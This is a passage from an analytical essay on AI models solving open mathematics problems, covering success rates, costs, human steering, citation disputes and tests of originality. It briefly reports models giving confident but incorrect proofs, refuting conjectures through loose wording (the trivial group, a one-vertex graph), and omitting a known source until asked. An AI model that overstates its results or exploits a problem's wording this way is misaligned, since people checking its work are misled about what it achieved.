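Alpöge's Lean code depends only on Lean's standard library, so it has to prove every background result that the library lacks, whereas a paper can cite known theorems. This routine groundwork makes the code longer and may account for some of its 12 fields. Applying the same measures to Sernau's 76,000 lines would give a better idea of how much breadth the argument needs. But the measures can show only which subjects the proof uses, not whether Alpöge or Claude thought of combining them.

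Zador compares Claude's approach to Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997 by searching through vast numbers of moves. The comparison fits the August run, in which 650 ideas failed, better than the November proof, for which Alpöge had narrowed the search by choosing an analogy and a setting.

He also recalls two forecasts by Terence Tao. In March 2026 Tao said that a problem like the Riemann hypothesis would probably need a new type of mathematics or a connection between previously unconnected areas. In October he said on a podcast that the hypothesis was still beyond AI, and that people and AI together might make further progress around 2050. The proof came five weeks later, so the October forecast was wrong. The March forecast may still turn out to be right. As far as anyone can tell, the proof needed no new type of mathematics, but its link between Stepanov's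 method and long chains of theta lifts could well be the kind of connection Tao had in mind.

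## How often do the models succeed, and how much do people contribute?

The proofs in the last three sections became famous because they worked, and companies say much less about the problems their models failed to solve. "Successes are announced and failures are not," Terence Tao said in a 2026 lecture that Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) quote in *FrontierMath Erdős*. If a company gives a model 1,000 open problems and the model solves 2% of them, the company can announce 20 proofs. It could announce just as many if the model had solved 20 problems out of 100, or 20 out of 20. A mathematician therefore can't tell from the number of announced proofs how likely the model is to help with her particular problem.

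Melanie Matchett Wood adds, in her comment on the unit distance disproof, that such a result doesn't show how often AI has wrongly claimed to have a proof. If the 2% model also wrote a confident but faulty proof for each of the other 980 problems, somebody would have to check 1,000 proofs to find the 20 correct ones.

### Studies that count the failures

In May 2026 a Google DeepMind team announced that its agent had resolved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems, or 2.5%, for a few hundred dollars each. The team used only problems that people had already written in formal logic, according to Quanta Magazine. Bloom, who runs the Erdős website, and Adamczewski examined the nine more closely. The 353 were formal statements, and some problems had several because they had parts or variants. The nine statements belong to seven problems, and the agent unambiguously resolved four of these. Two of the others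 are still open because the agent settled only some parts of one and a variant of the other.

The price covers only successful attempts. *h1* (2026), which describes another system for writing Lean proofs, reports costs in the same way. All 16 of h1's attempts at problem 125, which DeepMind's agent had solved, ended in software timeouts, so this method gives no cost for that problem. The published costs for DeepMind's full agent also leave out AlphaProof, a separate proof-finding system that the agent uses.

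Adamczewski and Bloom fixed their problems and budget in advance. Bloom looked for the most difficult and interesting of the 652 problems then open on his website, and the two turned his selection into 68 conjectures in Lean. Each model had up to 72 working hours and $300 to prove or disprove each conjecture. It had no internet access but could search an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, and the other four models solved none.

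According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the same model scores 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard problems with known answers. Part of the gap may come from Lean, because a model can find a correct argument and then reach its spending limit while formalising background results that Lean's library lacks. But Bloom had also picked problems that a great many people had failed to solve.

A random sample of conjectures gives a very different impression. In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) picked 200 recent mathematics papers at random and took one conjecture from each. They made up to three attempts at each conjecture, using a stronger OpenAI model each time and showing it the earlier failures. The models proposed 70 counterexamples and 55 proofs, and 84% of these passed a check by another copy of the model. The median attempt cost between $0.41 and $1.71,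 depending on the model.

The models produced a plausible answer to about half the conjectures for a few dollars each. No expert checked the answers, though, and many were less impressive than they sound. Among the counterexamples from the first two attempts that passed the check, roughly 60% were standard ones that a specialist would know to try. Some exploited loose wording. One model refuted a conjecture in number theory with the trivial group, which has a single element, and another offered a graph with one vertex and labelled it a "literal counterexample". The people who posed those conjectures had probably forgotten to exclude such cases. The third attempt produced fewer counterexamples, but they typically took more work.

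The rates of 3% and about 50% are compatible because the problems differ so much. A conjecture that is a few months old may have had no serious attention except from its author. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* grades the open problems in another collection by who would care about a solution. A "solid result" might interest only a subfield, while the median mathematician would want to know about a "breakthrough". Adamczewski and Bloom point out that 10–40% of the problems in that collection may have no solution of the required kind, so even a perfect model might not score above 60%.

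#### First Proof

An open problem can turn out to have a forgotten published answer. To avoid this, *First Proof* (2026) posed ten questions from its authors' own research. The authors had solved the questions but not published the solutions, which they posted online in encrypted form. The test covers only the last stage of research, after someone has found the question and the right framework for it.

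In the organisers' trials, public models including GPT-5.2 Pro produced confident proofs for all ten problems, but The Sociable reports that only two were correct. OpenAI spent a week on the problems with its latest internal models and claimed to have solved six, but mathematicians soon found possible gaps in at least one solution. eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems* credits the company with five. OpenAI's experts gave the model no proof strategies, but they reviewed its output and asked it to expand some answers. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, called the effort a "chaotic sprint" and admitted that the method left a lot to be desired.

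That first round had no official grading. *First Proof Second Batch* (2026) describes a stricter test of four systems on ten new problems. The systems were ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three programs that academic teams had built around public models. Thirty referees reviewed 39 submissions without knowing which system had written them. For seven of the ten problems, at least one submission received a passing grade. That count combines the results of all four systems, so no single system can have passed on more than seven. Jenne and colleagues note that on three problems, the model's argument differed from the known solution.

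### OpenAI's results of August and October

On 1 August OpenAI published ten results from an internal version of Astra, on problems where nobody had made progress on the main question for at least a decade. The problems range from how densely spheres can fill high-dimensional space to the difficulty of problems used in cryptography. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* calls the results "a selection" and says the tokens needed to find the solutions cost roughly $2,000 in total, but it doesn't give the number of failures. In a blog post, Willison (2026) complained that the failure count and the prompts were missing.

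Noam Brown of OpenAI confirmed that the company had tried other major problems without success. *OpenAI, updated* (Persiflage, 2026) repeats a rumour that it had tried about 500 problems, which would make the success rate 2%. Persiflage doesn't know how reliable the source is, but finds the number believable.

OpenAI disclosed more in October. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 372 problems in the release, slightly fewer than the 377 results in other reports. The model had tried about 4,000 problems, so it made progress on about 9% of them. OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63% of the 372, or about 234 problems, which is about 6% of those the model tried. Many of the other results covered only special cases. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42% of the results. Within four days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues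 consider a normal amount of repair for research mathematics.

Only 78 of the 372 results were counterexamples. Timothy Gowers was relieved in May that the unit distance result was a counterexample and not a proof, but this count makes his relief look less justified.

OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says that the average result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the cost of this at $100 to $1,000. The cost per success is much higher counting failures. The table below assumes that each failed attempt cost as much as a successful one, but failed attempts may have cost more, because a model can stop once it finds a proof.

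| Set of problems | Tried | Results | Cost per attempt | Cost per result, with failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Erdős, GPT-6 Astra | 68 | 2 | Up to $300 | Up to $10,200 |
| OpenAI, August | 500 (rumoured) | 10 | $200 | $10,000 |
| OpenAI, October | 4,000 | 372 | $100–$1,000 | $1,100–$11,000 |

All of these figures are less than a mathematician earns in a few months, but they exclude the cost of developing the model and of having people check its work.

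Most of the October results came from a single prompt, which Dent (2026) says in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* was given to a single agent. The proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis was an exception. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI didn't obtain it by the standard procedure, and they infer that it needed far more than three hours of computing. How OpenAI produced the other results therefore doesn't show whether anyone steered the model towards the combination of ideas in this proof.

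### Attention, patience or synthesis?

In his comment on the unit distance disproof, Daniel Litt writes that mathematicians follow their curiosity to a few questions and try to understand them deeply, while the best independent work by AI has come from trying whole lists of problems and solving some of them. Trying many problems makes a low success rate much more useful. A mathematician who took on two problems a year and solved 2% of them would wait 25 years, on average, for a success. A model with the same rate would solve 80 problems on a list of 4,000.

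A model may therefore succeed mainly because it works on problems that people have neglected. It may also be more patient than people, or better at synthesis, combining ideas that no single specialist would know. Patel's question is about synthesis, but patience or attention to neglected problems could produce as many proofs.

Many of the successes came about because few people had worked on the problems. Adamczewski and Bloom write that many of the Erdős problems AI had solved were obscure and needed only straightforward changes to well-known techniques. A mathematician quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* jokes that AI's results look astonishing in other people's fields, but in his own they mean that AI has beaten the only person who had seriously tried the problem in the last decade.

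What models solve also depends heavily on which problems people give them. After the August results, Levent Alpöge gave the same ten problems to Claude Fable, with a generic prompt and no internet access, and it solved five within a day. Its argument was essentially the same as Astra's for only one of the five, a conjecture about the volume of convex shapes. A model that was already available could therefore have solved these five problems earlier if somebody had posed them, much as Tyler Cowen had quipped in 2023. But five out of ten isn't Fable's success rate on open problems in general, because Astra had just solved all ten, so they were already known to be within a model's reach.

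Neglect can't explain every success. Noga Alon thinks it's fair to say that every mathematician in combinatorial geometry had thought about the unit distance problem. Somebody had already solved each of the First Proof problems. Bloom attributes results like the unit distance disproof to the models' "superhuman levels of patience" combined with knowledge of a vast range of techniques. He thinks models often produce their most surprising results by persisting with approaches that a person would have dismissed.

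Researchers could test whether persistence matters by giving a model the same problems with increasingly large computing budgets. *h1* plots success on six Erdős problems against the length and number of attempts. If success keeps rising with the budget, persistence matters, although a longer search also gives a model more chances to find a connection between fields.

Testing whether a model combines knowledge from different fields requires withholding some of that knowledge. Removing its access to papers isn't enough, because it has already learned much of the literature in training. Adamczewski and Bloom report that an offline collection of papers made no difference to accuracy on OEIS Open, a test on 492 conjectures about sequences of whole numbers. A better but extremely expensive experiment would train two models on the same text, except that one model's text would leave out any algebraic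 number theory beyond a textbook, and then give both models the unit distance problem.

Gowers suggests measuring a proof by the hints that an expert would need to find it. If the shortest useful set of hints takes $k$ bits to write down, and the expert then needs time $t$ to finish, the difficulty is roughly

$$2^k+t.$$

The first term is there because an expert without hints could in principle try all $2^k$ possible sets of hints. For the unit distance problem, one hint is to look for a counterexample, which takes a single bit. Another, from Will Sawin, is to try number fields of increasing degree while keeping the primes bounded. Gowers guesses that the full set would be fairly short, and much shorter than the set for Larry Guth and Nets Katz's proof about the number of distinct distances.

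Hints could also help separate the three explanations. If experts solve a problem once they agree to spend a month on it, the problem had lacked attention. If they solve it only after a year, it needed patience. If they remain stuck until somebody names a theorem from another field, they were missing the connection. It is too late to try this on the unit distance problem, because the experts know the answer. But a company with an unpublished proof could give the problem to a group of experts, release hints one at a time, and publish the proof afterwards.

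The statistician Nate Silver asked what human mathematicians would have achieved with the same resources and strong incentives. The blogger thezvi doubts that money would help much in the short term, since mathematicians already work hard on proofs and take years to train. But paying them to work on different problems would at least show how many of those problems had gone unsolved only for lack of attention.

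### What people did

People contributed to almost all of these results in different ways. Before a model can solve a problem, somebody has to choose it and state it clearly. Bloom did this for the Erdős problems, and where Erdős had left a problem ambiguous, Bloom worked out the most sensible version. Jared Duker Lichtman told Quanta Magazine that AI companies then realised Bloom's website could serve as a benchmark.

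A prompt can matter even when it contains no mathematics. Kevin Barreto and Liam Price made Erdős problems seem easier than they were, a practice Barreto describes as "gaslighting" the model. This gives the model no method, but it encourages the model to look for a solution as if there were one to find. A colleague who encouraged a mathematician in this way would not be credited with the proof.

People contribute more of the mathematics when they steer the model. The clearest case is Alpöge's work on the Riemann hypothesis, where he gave Claude the analogy with Stepanov's method.

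Checking often takes more expertise than prompting. Price passes each solution to a fresh chatbot, asks it to find mistakes, and repeats this until the solution seems to work. He says he doesn't know enough mathematics to verify the final version, so Barreto has helped him find mathematicians who do. OpenAI asked Litt to check the unit distance proof because he knew about the infinite towers of number fields used in it. He soon convinced himself that the proof was correct.

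People may then have to rewrite the proof. OpenAI's staff turned the ten August arguments into papers with the help of the model that had found them. Pearl (2026) reports in *OpenAI Trumpet's 3 More Math and Science Results* that in late October the company instead gave three new results to outside experts, whom it calls "shepherds", to complete. One of the results was a disproof of the exponential time hypothesis, a standard assumption about how long certain computations must take.

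People also generalise what models find. Wouter van Doorn, who works in customer service and almost completed a master's degree in mathematics, takes an idea from a model, works out why it is true, and simplifies and extends it. He says his final proofs are simpler and more general than ChatGPT's, but that AI deserves most of the credit for many of his recent papers because the ideas weren't his.

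Checking, rewriting and generalising usually happen after the model has found its main idea, so they don't affect whether the model made the connection. A person steering the model can supply the connection, and so can a prompt that mentions the right theorem. Even an agent that works from a single prompt, with no later steering, could get a hint from that prompt. OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of its October results, so outsiders can't check the other prompts for hints.

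## How can a new idea be told from an uncredited old one?

A model may have picked up an idea from a paper in its training text even when nobody hinted at it in the prompt. Arguments about originality often mix up whether somebody had already published the idea with whether combining published ideas counts as doing something new. The first is a question of fact that a good literature search can often settle, while the second depends on what "new" means. Finding one step of a proof in an old preprint shows that the step was already published, but leaves open whether the whole proof is a discovery.

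### Complaints about missing citations

Melanie Matchett Wood complains in her comment on the unit distance proof that the model's write-up doesn't properly cite a history of closely related ideas. She told Scientific American that if a person had known those results and left them out, it would be "professional malpractice". Victor Wang, in the same paper by Alon and colleagues, asks whether Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna, whose work on infinite towers the model probably used, ever imagined that an AI would derive headline results from it, perhaps with large financial consequences. He also asks whether mathematicians who put their papers online for free want AI to have them too.

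OpenAI's ten results of August 2026 drew angrier complaints. One result lowered a famous upper limit from 1978 on how densely spheres can fill high-dimensional space. Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University writes in *Does the inability to perform simple literature/web searches really reflect "superhuman intelligence"?* (2026) that he is "deeply impressed" by the result, but that OpenAI presented as its first new idea a step he had already published.

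The idea concerns a method that Henry Cohn and Noam Elkies introduced in 2003. They showed that certain functions $f$ give upper limits on density. The function must never be positive beyond a certain distance from the origin, and its Fourier transform, which breaks it up into waves, must never be negative. It is hard to control both at once. For a function that depends only on the distance $r$ from the origin, the Mellin transform

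$$M(s)=\int_0^\infty f(r)\,r^{s-1}\,dr$$

makes this easier. In $n$ dimensions, taking the Fourier transform of $f$ simply replaces $M(s)$ by $M(n-s)$ times a known factor. Miller and Cohn had applied the Mellin transform to these functions in a 2016 preprint, which OpenAI didn't cite. When Miller searched Google for "Cohn Elkies Mellin Transform", the preprint was the first result.

Miller says OpenAI "surely" trained its models on the preprint, and asks what else could explain the similarity. But the Mellin transform is a standard tool for functions of this kind, so a model could have arrived at it independently. OpenAI should have cited the preprint either way, because mathematicians who rediscover something are expected to credit the earlier paper once they know about it, and one search was enough to find this one. Miller's charge of plagiarism is harder to establish, since it requires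 the model to have copied. He also told Scientific American, in *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, that the problem looked "completely systematic", although by his own account he had stopped checking soon after the second page.

The other dispute was about groups, which are collections of operations, such as symmetries, that one can combine and undo. A group is sofic if permutations of a finite set can imitate any finite part of its multiplication table with as small a share of errors as one likes. Mathematicians had wondered since about 1999 whether every group is sofic, and OpenAI's model Astra found one that isn't. Andreas Thom of the Dresden University of Technology recognised his work with Gábor Kun in the proof.

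HUN-REN, the Hungarian research network that Kun works for, describes how the proof builds on two earlier results. In 2016, Kun showed that finite graphs approximating a group with a rigidity property called property (T) can be divided into well-connected pieces, or expanders. In 2019, Kun and Thom showed that if there is only one such piece, any group that commutes with the rigid group must have good finite approximations of its own. Astra found a way to match up the separate pieces so that the 2019 theorem applies. It then used Thompson's group V, which has no such approximations, as the commuting group. This contradiction shows that the larger group can't be sofic.

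OpenAI's manuscript names both earlier results as its main inputs. The dispute was about the announcement, which said that the ten problems had "seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade" (quoted that day by Willison, 2026). That was false for this problem, since Kun and Thom's paper was seven years old. Fournier-Facio (2026) notes in *A torsion-free non-sofic group* that OpenAI removed the claim two days later. He told Scientific American that the company's mathematicians had done their best to give credit, and blamed its "big PR machine".

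A spokesperson replied that OpenAI took responsibility for the results' correctness and was meeting the standards "generally expected of human mathematicians". The company planned small updates to the paper that week. Miller hadn't received an answer by 16 August. OpenAI had written in the announcement that attribution "should honestly reflect how a result was produced" to explain why people shouldn't claim authorship of a model-generated proof. Miller's complaint was instead about whose ideas the proof contained. The Leiden Declaration, a statement by mathematicians about AI that OpenAI's announcement mentions with respect, also covers the crediting of ideas. According to Math Scholar's *Mathematicians address artificial intelligence* (2026), its signers worry that software that draws heavily on published mathematics may undermine proper attribution.

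### Which part was new?

Besides complaining, Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at Cambridge, posted his own construction of a non-sofic group on the evening of the announcement. His construction shows fairly precisely which part of Astra's proof is new.

Astra's proof has two main parts. The first is a general criterion, the consequence of Kun and Thom's work described above. The second is a group that meets it. Such a group is hard to find because groups resembling Thompson's almost never have property (T). Astra used groups of matrices over a Leavitt algebra, which do have the property. Two mathematicians had independently connected these groups to Thompson's by 2004. Fournier-Facio calls this "a clever choice", but he was able to replace the whole second part with a fairly standard argument that used only things he had known before seeing the proof. He couldn't do without the criterion,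 so he concludes that it is the key novelty.

He thinks experts who knew the 2019 paper could probably have proved the criterion if somebody had stated it. They might not have thought to state it, because there are countless ways to try to strengthen Kun and Thom's theorem, and most lead to false or useless statements. In his view, AI models can "throw things at the wall and see what sticks". By 7 August, Kun and Thom had used the criterion to construct more non-sofic groups.

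This way of locating novelty could work for other proofs. Someone gives an expert every piece of a proof except one and sees whether the expert can easily supply the missing piece. The test's weakness is that the expert already knows the problem has a solution.

People may also be late to notice links to earlier work. *An example of a non-sofic hyperbolic group* (2026) simplifies an AI-generated construction based on an earlier result of OpenAI's. It credits the mathematician Ian Agol with pointing out that work by Zeev Dvir, who proved the finite field Kakeya conjecture, bears on the argument's crucial step.

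### Why a missing citation proves so little

Wood explains that mathematicians are used to drawing conclusions from missing citations because professional norms require authors to cite work that influenced them. If a person leaves out a closely related paper, colleagues assume that the person didn't know about it and found the idea independently.

Some invented numbers show how much this depends on the norm. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a mathematician knew an earlier paper, and that someone who knew it would fail to cite it only 5% of the time. Someone who didn't know it never cites it. After seeing that the citation is missing, the chance that the mathematician knew the paper is

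$$\frac{0.05\times0.5}{0.05\times0.5+1\times0.5}\approx 5\%.$$

Suppose instead that there is a 95% chance that a model learned the paper in training, and that it omits papers it has learned 80% of the time. The same calculation then gives a 94% chance that the model learned the paper, even though it didn't cite it. The missing citation is almost worthless as evidence here, though it was strong evidence in the first case. GPT-5's proof about binary codes is a real example of a missing citation. It matched Noga Alon's published proof, and the model named his paper only when somebody asked for background.

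A model could work out an argument from scratch even though the same argument was in its training text, since the experiments on two-step questions show that models often fail to recall facts they have learned. Independent rediscovery is very hard to establish because the proof would look the same either way. A person can point to dated notebooks or to colleagues who were there, but a model has only its reasoning trace, which may not show where an idea came from.

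### Unpublished work

Searching the literature can't reveal an idea that a mathematician has shared only with a chatbot. Thom and a colleague had spent months discussing their work with ChatGPT before August. According to Notebookcheck's *Plainly dishonest* (2026), he asked OpenAI whether those conversations had become training data, and whether the model could look them up while it worked on the proof. Mark Sellke replied in one line that this had not happened. Thom believes the reply addresses only whether the model could look up the chats, which he considers misleading.

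Thom doesn't claim to have proof, but he was suspicious because Astra had extended his work with Kun, whereas most researchers favoured methods from the theory of quantum games. That is weak evidence, since the 2019 paper was public. Stronger evidence is that Thom had been discussing how to match expanders, which was the new step in Astra's proof. But this step fills the obvious gap between Kun's theorem and the later one, so anyone who tried to join the two would have needed it.

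The same question came up a week into September over the Navier–Stokes equations. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge had been using Claude and OpenAI's Codex to study closely related equations for most of a year. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) quotes OpenAI's account, in which the company heard a rumour on 1 September that two of the million-dollar Millennium Prize problems had been solved. It set its new model to work on all the open ones, and about 88 hours later the agents had a solution for Navier–Stokes. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before publication, and that the proofs differ significantly. It also says it is unlikely, though not impossible, that "de-identified data" from the pair's use of its products helped to improve its models.

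Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that Buckmaster questioned whether OpenAI had followed a research direction it learned about from the pair's work. But Scientific American credits Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, rather than the pair, with first developing the approach that the AI used.

OpenAI says that by default it doesn't train on what enterprise customers type, and that people with personal accounts can opt out. Thom opted out on 29 June, but that doesn't show whether OpenAI trained on his earlier chats. In a report by The Verge, he argues that de-identification may remove a mathematician's name but leaves the mathematical idea intact. Only OpenAI can check whether that idea was in its training data, so he wants the company to disclose the basis for its denial.

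### The argument that models only recombine

Suppose all of these factual questions had answers, and every part of some proof turned out to have a source. Many people would conclude that the model had discovered nothing. Scientific American's report on the August results leans this way when it puts them down to patience in assembling puzzle pieces, and not to any profound intellectual leap. Spelled out, the argument is:

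1. Everything a model produces comes from its training text and its prompt.
2. So a model's proof only recombines things that people have already written.
3. Recombining existing things is not discovery.
4. So models discover nothing.

Premise 1 leaves out what models can learn from sources other than human writing. Reinforcement learning favours attempts that succeed, even if nobody has written anything like them. An agent that runs a program and gets an unexpected number back has also learned something that wasn't in its training text. These additions are small compared with the vast body of human writing, but most mathematicians also add little to what they have read.

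A bigger problem is that "recombine" means different things in premises 2 and 3. If it covers any rearrangement of existing words, symbols and rules of logic, premise 2 is true of every proof. A Lean proof of any theorem, for example, combines standard axioms and rules. But premise 3 then implies that nobody has ever discovered anything in mathematics. If "recombine" means putting published methods together without changing them, premise 3 is more plausible, but premise 2 is then a factual claim to check for each proof. It is false for the unit distance proof, whose two central lemmas were new, and for Astra's criterion about groups.

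Human proofs often recombine in this stricter sense too, as Dvir's and Yitang Zhang's did. Henri Poincaré argued in 1908 that mathematical invention consists of choosing the few useful combinations from an enormous number of useless ones, and that the most fruitful often join ideas from distant fields. Arithmetic supports him, since there are about $8\times10^{27}$ ways to choose five ideas from a million. Picking out a particular five therefore takes about 93 bits of information, even if all million ideas have been published.

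A more careful critic can drop premise 3 and say that people invented the concepts models combine, and that no model has yet added an important concept of its own. That claim is much harder to answer, and it fits the 2026 proofs that mathematicians have understood so far. But a critic who makes it concedes that models make the kind of discovery Patel asked about.

#### Boden's three kinds of creativity

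Margaret Boden, a philosopher and cognitive scientist at the University of Sussex, offered a more useful vocabulary long before language models existed. She distinguished three kinds of creativity:

- Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as when a physicist compares an atom to the solar system.
- Exploratory creativity finds new possibilities within an established style or set of rules.
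- Transformational creativity changes the rules, so that people can have ideas which were impossible before. Her examples include non-Euclidean geometry, which drops one of Euclid's axioms.

Boden also distinguished ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that are new in history. GPT-5's proof about codes may have been new to the model, if it worked the proof out for itself, but Alon's paper means the proof can't have been new in history.

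The proof of the cycle double cover conjecture is mostly exploratory, because it keeps to labels that graph theorists had used for decades. The unit distance proof is combinational, but it may be slightly transformational too. Arul Shankar describes two changes of perspective in it. One is to fix the primes and vary the field, which is familiar in some parts of number theory. The other is to let the field's degree grow without limit, which is much less common in problems about a space of fixed dimension, such as the plane. If the old rules were to choose a field and keep it, the model changed them, but if they were only to use the integers of a number field, it explored a larger space within them.

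In 1998 Boden predicted that generating new ideas would be easier for AI than evaluating them. Models have had many of their clearest successes in mathematics, the field where computers can do most of the evaluating, at least for correctness.

#### Unusual combinations in highly cited papers

If combining old work disqualified a discovery, the most influential papers should be those that combine least. Brian Uzzi, Satyam Mukherjee, Michael Stringer and Ben Jones examined this in *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact* (2013), using 17.9 million papers from all fields of science. For every pair of journals in a paper's reference list, they compared how often other papers cited both journals with how often this would happen by chance. They used the median pair to measure how conventional most of the paper's sources were, and the most unusual tenth of pairs to check whether it also contained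 surprising combinations. They counted a paper as a hit if it was among the 5% most cited in its field and year.

| Bulk of the references | Includes unusual pairs | Hits per 100 papers |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional | Yes | 9.11 |
| Conventional | No | 5.82 |
| Unconventional | Yes | 5.33 |
| Unconventional | No | 2.05 |

Papers that were mainly conventional but added a few unusual combinations were therefore the most successful, becoming hits at nearly twice the average rate. Teams were 37.7% more likely than single authors to add an unusual combination to otherwise familiar work. The study shows a correlation, and citations measure attention, which is only roughly related to quality. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the view that combining old ideas is a lesser activity. The unit distance proof also combines the familiar with the unusual, since most of it is well-known algebraic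 number theory and the surprise is where the model applied it.

Applying this method to AI proofs directly would be difficult, because it relies on authors to list their sources.

### Measuring an idea by its hints

Timothy Gowers's measure of difficulty does not require deciding what counts as new. It is $2^k+t$, where $k$ is the number of bits of hints and $t$ is the remaining time. He calls it "Kolmogorov complexity modulo experts", after Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string. It came out of discussions with Jacob Loader, Marco dos Santos and Anand Tadipatri.

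Gowers counts the bits by imagining a hint book that translates strings of 0s and 1s into advice, with short codes for generally useful advice and long codes for very specific advice. For the unit distance proof, the first hint is to look for a counterexample. The second, also generic, leads the expert to generalise Erdős's grid to other number systems. The third is Will Sawin's hint about increasing the degree.

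The table illustrates this with invented numbers, except for the first hint's single bit. In this example, trying one string from the hint book takes an hour, the second hint takes 6 bits, and the third takes 10.

| Hints | $k$ | $2^k$ | $t$ in hours | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,001 |
| First | 1 | 2 | 200,000 | 200,002 |
| First and second | 7 | 128 | 20,000 | 20,128 |
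| All three | 17 | 131,072 | 1,000 | 132,072 |
| All three, with the third cut to 6 bits | 13 | 8,192 | 1,000 | 9,192 |

The difficulty of the problem is the smallest total an expert can achieve. If the third hint takes 10 bits to specify, it isn't worth having, because guessing it would take longer than solving the problem without it. But Gowers points out that the hint is much less specific in context, since the expert is already thinking about number fields and only needs to replace one field with a sequence of them. The hint therefore takes fewer bits, which makes it worth having and the problem easier.

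Gowers bases his guess about Larry Guth and Nets Katz's proof on its several surprising ideas, which had no obvious connection to the problem. The number of strings to try grows exponentially with the number of such ideas. If one idea takes 15 bits to specify, there are about 33,000 strings to try, while three such ideas give about $3.5\times10^{13}$. He admits he is "speculating wildly", and nobody can check the comparison without writing out both sets of hints.

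The measure correctly gives retrieval a difficulty close to zero. If the whole answer is already in print, the only hint an expert needs is to look it up, and that hint is short and generic however clever the proof is. The measure also shows why a rumour can be valuable. OpenAI started its Navier–Stokes effort because it had heard that somebody had succeeded. The rumour contained no mathematics, but it was a reason to spend millions of dollars on looking. Willison compares this to computer security, where a rumour that some program has a flaw may now be enough for others to find it.

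Gowers himself raises several objections, one of which is that a short hint can be very surprising. He had never thought of trying to disprove the unit distance conjecture, so being told to do so would have been worth more than one bit to him. The standard correction in information theory is to count a hint as $-\log_2 q$ bits if the expert gave it probability $q$ of being right. This hint is then worth one bit to someone who thought the conjecture had a 50% chance of being false, and 5.6 bits to someone who thought the chance was 2%.

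The formula also doesn't account for whether an expert can tell that a partial hint is working. Sawin's hint has two halves, raising the degree and keeping the primes small. Neither half helps without the other, so if each takes 5 bits to specify, an expert may have to try all $32\times32=1{,}024$ combinations. If each half helped by itself, the expert could find them one at a time in at most $32+32=64$ tries. Having no sign of partial progress is one reason a proof that looks easy afterwards can be hard to find.

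Another weakness is that the measure depends on the expert. A combinatorialist who has never studied infinite towers of number fields would need far more than three hints, whereas Sawin needed fewer than most people. The measure therefore can't give a single difficulty for a proof that crosses fields unless the expert's field is specified. This may be an advantage for Patel's question. If specialists in the problem's own field need long hints but specialists in another field need only short ones, the missing step was connecting the two fields. If everybody needs long hints, the proof required something else.

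In May, Gowers thought AI might have an advantage mainly on problems whose solutions need few hints. But he also bet that models would soon solve many problems that people couldn't dismiss as easier than they had looked. Within five months, AI had solved one such problem, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had expected to need new concepts. A set of hints for that proof would test his hint-based measure better than the unit distance proof does.

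### Tests that could settle it

The most direct test of whether a model can make a discovery is to train one only on text from before the discovery, so that the text cannot contain the answer, and then give it the problem. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has suggested stopping the training text at 1911 and seeing whether the model arrives at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

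Researchers have run simpler versions. In 2019 Vahe Tshitoyan and colleagues trained a much more basic system, which represents each word as a list of numbers, on materials science abstracts published before various dates. They looked for materials that the system associated with turning heat into electricity but that no abstract had yet linked to this use. Its top 50 suggestions were eight times as likely as randomly chosen materials to be studied for this use within the next five years. This shows that old papers contain clues about later work. But it measures which materials scientists went on to study, and a material can be studied without turning out to be useful.

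For language models, the main obstacle is the shortage of old text. Ranke-4B, a family of models that researchers at the University of Zurich and elsewhere described in December 2025, includes one trained only on text from before 1913. It has four billion weights and was trained on 80 billion tokens, a tiny fraction of what current models use. If a model like this failed to find general relativity, the most likely explanation would be that it was weak at physics. A success would need checking too, because one misdated book or a modern preface in a scanned edition could reveal the answer. The question could also reveal it, since asking whether gravity might be the curvature of space and time supplies most of the idea. Einstein himself had a hint from his friend Marcel Grossmann, who directed him to the geometry he needed.

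Every model's training text stops at some date, so testing a model on later discoveries avoids the shortage of text. Alpöge's trial of Claude Fable on OpenAI's ten August problems is the closest so far to a full-scale date-limited test. Fable was already in use when OpenAI published Astra's proofs, and it had no internet access, so it couldn't have copied them, though it could still have copied from older papers.

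Searching the training text could show whether a particular idea was there. In April 2025 the Allen Institute for AI released OLMoTrace, which takes an answer from one of the institute's open models and, within seconds, finds word-for-word matches among trillions of tokens of training text. It would therefore miss an argument that the model had put into new notation, which is the case that matters most in mathematics. Another technique, influence functions, estimates how much an answer would change if a given document had been left out of training. It can detect a paraphrase, but it takes a lot of computation and is only approximate. Outsiders can't use either technique on models whose training data is secret, but a company could let an independent auditor run the search. The auditor would look for Thom's conversations in his case and the 2016 preprint in Miller's.

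Using unpublished problems, like those in First Proof, ensures that a model can't copy a published answer. It doesn't show where the ideas combined in the model's answer came from, and the model must not have access to the solution through other routes either. Scientific American reported that the First Proof team required access and transparency from any AI company that wanted to take part in the second round. Thom's and Buckmaster's complaints suggest that whoever sets the problems also shouldn't have worked on them with the chatbot of a company whose model is being tested.

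## Do models connect fields outside mathematics?

Dwarkesh Patel's original example was a medical cure, and a cure is much harder to check than a proof. Lean usually accepts or rejects a proof within minutes or hours, at little cost. A hypothesis about a drug needs tests on cells, then animals, then patients. Claude went through 650 failed ideas about the zeta function before it found its August result. If each idea had needed a one-week laboratory experiment, testing them one at a time would have taken twelve and a half years.

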